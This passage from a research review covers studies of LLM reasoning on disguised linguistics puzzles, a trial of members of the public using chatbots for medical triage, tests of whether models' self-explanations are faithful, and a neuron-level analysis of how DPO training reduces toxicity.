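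*Don’t Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026), a paper from outside the lab, found similar effects with other kinds of puzzle. When logic, number and direction problems were disguised, performance fell by an average of 47% for GPT-4o and 27% for GPT-5. But some of the changes made the relationships in a problem less direct, which may have added reasoning steps as well as removing familiar wording.

Khouja and colleagues also scored each model on its worst version of each question, which reduced GPT-5's result to 29%. They saw this as evidence that its reasoning was brittle. But some of the drop is built into the measure, because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average.

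### Newer models on unseen puzzles

The LingOly-TOO paper covers models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer models have done much better on a related test. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five puzzles from the individual contest at that year's International Linguistics Olympiad, which were new and so could not have been in the models' training data. Members of the official jury marked the answers and explanations without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, enough for a gold medal and fourth place among the 255 human contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

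The strongest models can therefore solve hard puzzles of this kind, which Khouja and colleagues had called an open challenge. We cannot infer from this result what Opus 4.8 would score on LingOly-TOO, because the olympiad puzzles were in their original spelling and the jury also gave marks for explanations. The jurors noticed that models sometimes explained the same feature of a language in contradictory ways from one question to the next. Khouja and colleagues had seen similar inconsistency in Claude 3.7's written reasoning. However, the newer models had to write a separate explanation for each question, which may have contributed to the contradictions.

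Sánchez and colleagues also checked whether prior knowledge had helped, by removing the languages' names and background details. Opus 4.8's automatic score fell from 60.1 to 57.2, with a margin of error running from a 15-point fall to a 10-point rise. They concluded that prior knowledge made no significant difference, but a range this wide does not rule out a sizeable effect. The check also left the languages' words unchanged, so Opus 4.8 may have recognised some of them. When it had to pick the genuine word from four options, it was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Swapping the letters would have made the words in the puzzles much harder to recognise.

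## Evidence from experiments with people and with models

A benchmark tests a model on its own, but someone asking a model about a bad headache has to describe the headache, make sense of the reply and decide what to do. The medical experiment Bean led tested these steps with members of the public. *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

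### What reached the participants

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults read short descriptions of a patient and imagined being that patient. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). For each scenario, participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

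The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list for that scenario.

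| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

When participants rather than researchers described the case, the models produced about a quarter fewer relevant answers. Participants then left about half of the remaining relevant answers out of their final answers. Command R+'s responses included a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average, although the margins of error overlap.

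Participants were not good at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than random picks from the suggestions. Since one match was enough, participants' shorter lists also gave them fewer chances to include one, which may explain part of the drop.

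Controls had 1.76 times the LLM users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the LLM users named one, about 47% of controls did. Controls were also more likely to name serious "red flag" conditions.

The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of disposition. Overall, 43.0% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so there was less accuracy to lose when people used them. GPT-4o users were nevertheless more willing than controls to recommend LLMs to family and friends for medical purposes.

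Controls in the trial were better at naming conditions, but no better at deciding where to seek care. They also chose their own sources, so the trial did not separately test people who relied on judgment alone. The researchers therefore go too far when they conclude, on Synthetic Society's page about the trial, that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment".

### What went wrong in the conversations

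The team read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models made mistakes too. In two cases, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, they focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, though the participants were in the UK. But some users recovered from errors, including one who steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain from kidney stones.

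In one case, two people described the brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o and got opposite advice. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduced the exchanges. GPT-4o told one user it might be a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, but told the other to go to the emergency room. Bean said that "very, very small words make very big differences."

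Only the second user wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a main warning sign of this kind of bleed. The case is therefore partly an example of missing information. But the omission does not excuse the first reply, because both users had mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can also indicate meningitis.

Other researchers have begun to reuse the trial's 1,800 conversations with LLMs. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two experts rated how well the models communicated in 12 of the longest conversations. The experts sometimes disagreed, as when a model failed to reply and one took it for a technical fault and the other for hostility.

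### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

The team also examined whether a benchmark would have predicted these results. It tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, which uses medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right.

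An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a set of possible answers. It does not test whether a model can find out what a patient has left unsaid, or whether the patient will understand the reply. Some of the mismatch may also be noise, since there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage.

In a test that seems closer to real use, the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as people did, and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time.

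The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on disposition in one scenario than in another, people scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores had no relationship to people's scores.

Each of these comparisons used only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide. They also tested only one simulator with one set of instructions. A simulator built from the trial's transcripts, with their omissions and closed questions, might do better.

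### How far the result reaches

The participants were not ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic, and the trial cannot show which effect would be larger. A real patient can also answer a follow-up question about something the scenario did not mention. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommended more realistic tests once models succeed on the written ones.

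The scenarios also covered common conditions, which many people can look up. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used an LLM chose the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those who did not. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical training probably helped the students judge the LLM's suggestions, and a rare disease left more room for the LLM to help.

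The models are now old. Bean and colleagues called their results a lower bound on performance, but did not assume that stronger models would close the gap with real users. Two newer studies bear on this, though neither settles it:

- *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Across 960 responses to cases that clinicians had written, it treated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. No members of the public took part, so the errors came from the system itself.
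- Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is closer to the Oxford experiment. This randomised trial enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 and compared an LLM with a search engine. It is complete, but its results do not seem to be public yet.

Comparing percentages across such studies is risky. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a systematic review of 19 studies, found that symptom-checking apps gave the right advice on where to seek care from 11.5% to about 90% of the time. The Oxford trial's comparison with controls is therefore more informative than its 43% figure.

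No one seems to have written a formal rebuttal of the trial. The only amendment, a *Publisher Correction* by Bean, Payne and colleagues, fixes the labels on one axis of a figure.

### Can a model say what would change its answer?

One participant in the trial trusted a chatbot because "the AI seemed pretty confident". An explanation would be a better basis for trust if it were faithful, meaning that it reflected what determines the model's answers. Mayne has led two studies of whether models' explanations are faithful, and their findings appear to conflict.

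In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested self-generated counterfactual explanations, in which a model describes how an input would have to change for its answer to change. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a man whose blood pressure is 135, and would switch its prediction at 125. The useful explanation is that a reading of 125 would have changed the answer. An explanation that gives 130 is false, because the model would still predict heart disease, while one that gives 80 is true but of little use to a doctor.

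The researchers called an explanation valid if the proposed change really did alter the model's answer when they put the new case to it in a fresh conversation. They called it minimal if no smaller change would have worked. They measured any overshoot as

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x\*)

where x is the original case, x′ is the model's proposal and x\* is the nearest case that changes the answer. The distance d is a fraction of the full range of the data. If blood pressure were the only feature and covered a range of 100 points, the proposal of 80 would have an excess distance of 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45.

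To find x\*, the team needed to know a model's answer to every possible case, so it built three small datasets, on income, house prices and heart disease. Each contained every combination of values for two to four features, and none had more than 1,936 cases. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, made a prediction for each case and then proposed a change.

When the models had no further instructions, their proposals were nearly always valid but far too large. All of o3's proposals were valid, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 often chose the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

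When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models overcorrected, often proposing changes that were too small. On the income data, the average share of valid proposals fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. The valid ones were close to the boundary, but across all models and datasets only 14.9% were exactly minimal.

The pattern held across different wordings and ways of measuring distance. When the team reworded the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 ways, 91.4% of its failed proposals failed every time, so a shifting boundary does not explain most of the failures. Outside research supports part of this finding. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) also found that models' predictions often disagree with their own counterfactuals.

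### Can an explanation help someone predict the model?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) started from a different idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The collaboration extended well beyond the lab, with Mayne and Justin Singh Kang of Berkeley contributing equally and Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind as last author. Mahdi was also a co-author.

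The team drew 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. One of 18 models answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The measure was normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

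For example, if explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 33%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of between 11.0% and 36.5%. The average gain was 6.0% on the moral dilemmas and 42.8% on the diabetes dataset.

Even with the best explanations, about two-thirds of the prediction errors remained, and some explanations made predictions worse. For the ten models whose rates the paper lists, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose for a car to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so a preference for not intervening cannot explain both choices.

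To test whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor as much, the team replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG, which Mayne and colleagues took as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the original gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself.

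### How both results can hold

The two studies set different standards. In the blood pressure example, a model might explain that it predicted heart disease mainly because the reading was high. An observer could then guess that a much lower reading would change the prediction, which would count as a success in the 2026 study. The 2025 study also required the threshold at which the prediction changes, 125, which this explanation doesn't give.

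The 2026 study also used newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so improvements in the models may account for some of the difference. Running both tests on the same models would settle this. For now, a doctor who wants to know the threshold would do better to change the reading and ask the model again than to rely on the model's estimate of it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, is more sceptical, arguing that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit LLMs' self-explanations, partly because a model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per case in their main experiment, but they also ran two models repeatedly. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, they calculated that even perfect knowledge of its usual answers would give an NSG of only 77.8%. Its measured NSG was 35.6%, so randomness explained less than half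 of the shortfall.

### Tracing what safety training changes

Researchers can also look for the causes of a model's behaviour directly, without asking the model. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO) this way, training each of four small models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. They then copied the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons from each trained model into the version without DPO training. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, which is evidence against an earlier account that DPO works mainly by quietening a few "toxic" neurons.

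They then sorted all the neurons that had shifted away from toxicity into four groups, by whether they pushed towards or against toxic text and whether their activity was positive or negative before training. Copying all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, and slightly less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The groups cover every combination of these two properties, so they are a classification of neurons, not four separate mechanisms.

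The editing test is stronger evidence because it did not use the trained models' activity. The researchers adjusted just over half of the neurons by 1%, in directions that should reduce toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's toxicity score fell from 0.507 to 0.125, compared with 0.191 after DPO. Llama scored 0.241, the same as after DPO. However, all four models reproduced ordinary Wikipedia text less accurately after the edits than after DPO. The largest model had eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so the explanation may not hold for much larger models.
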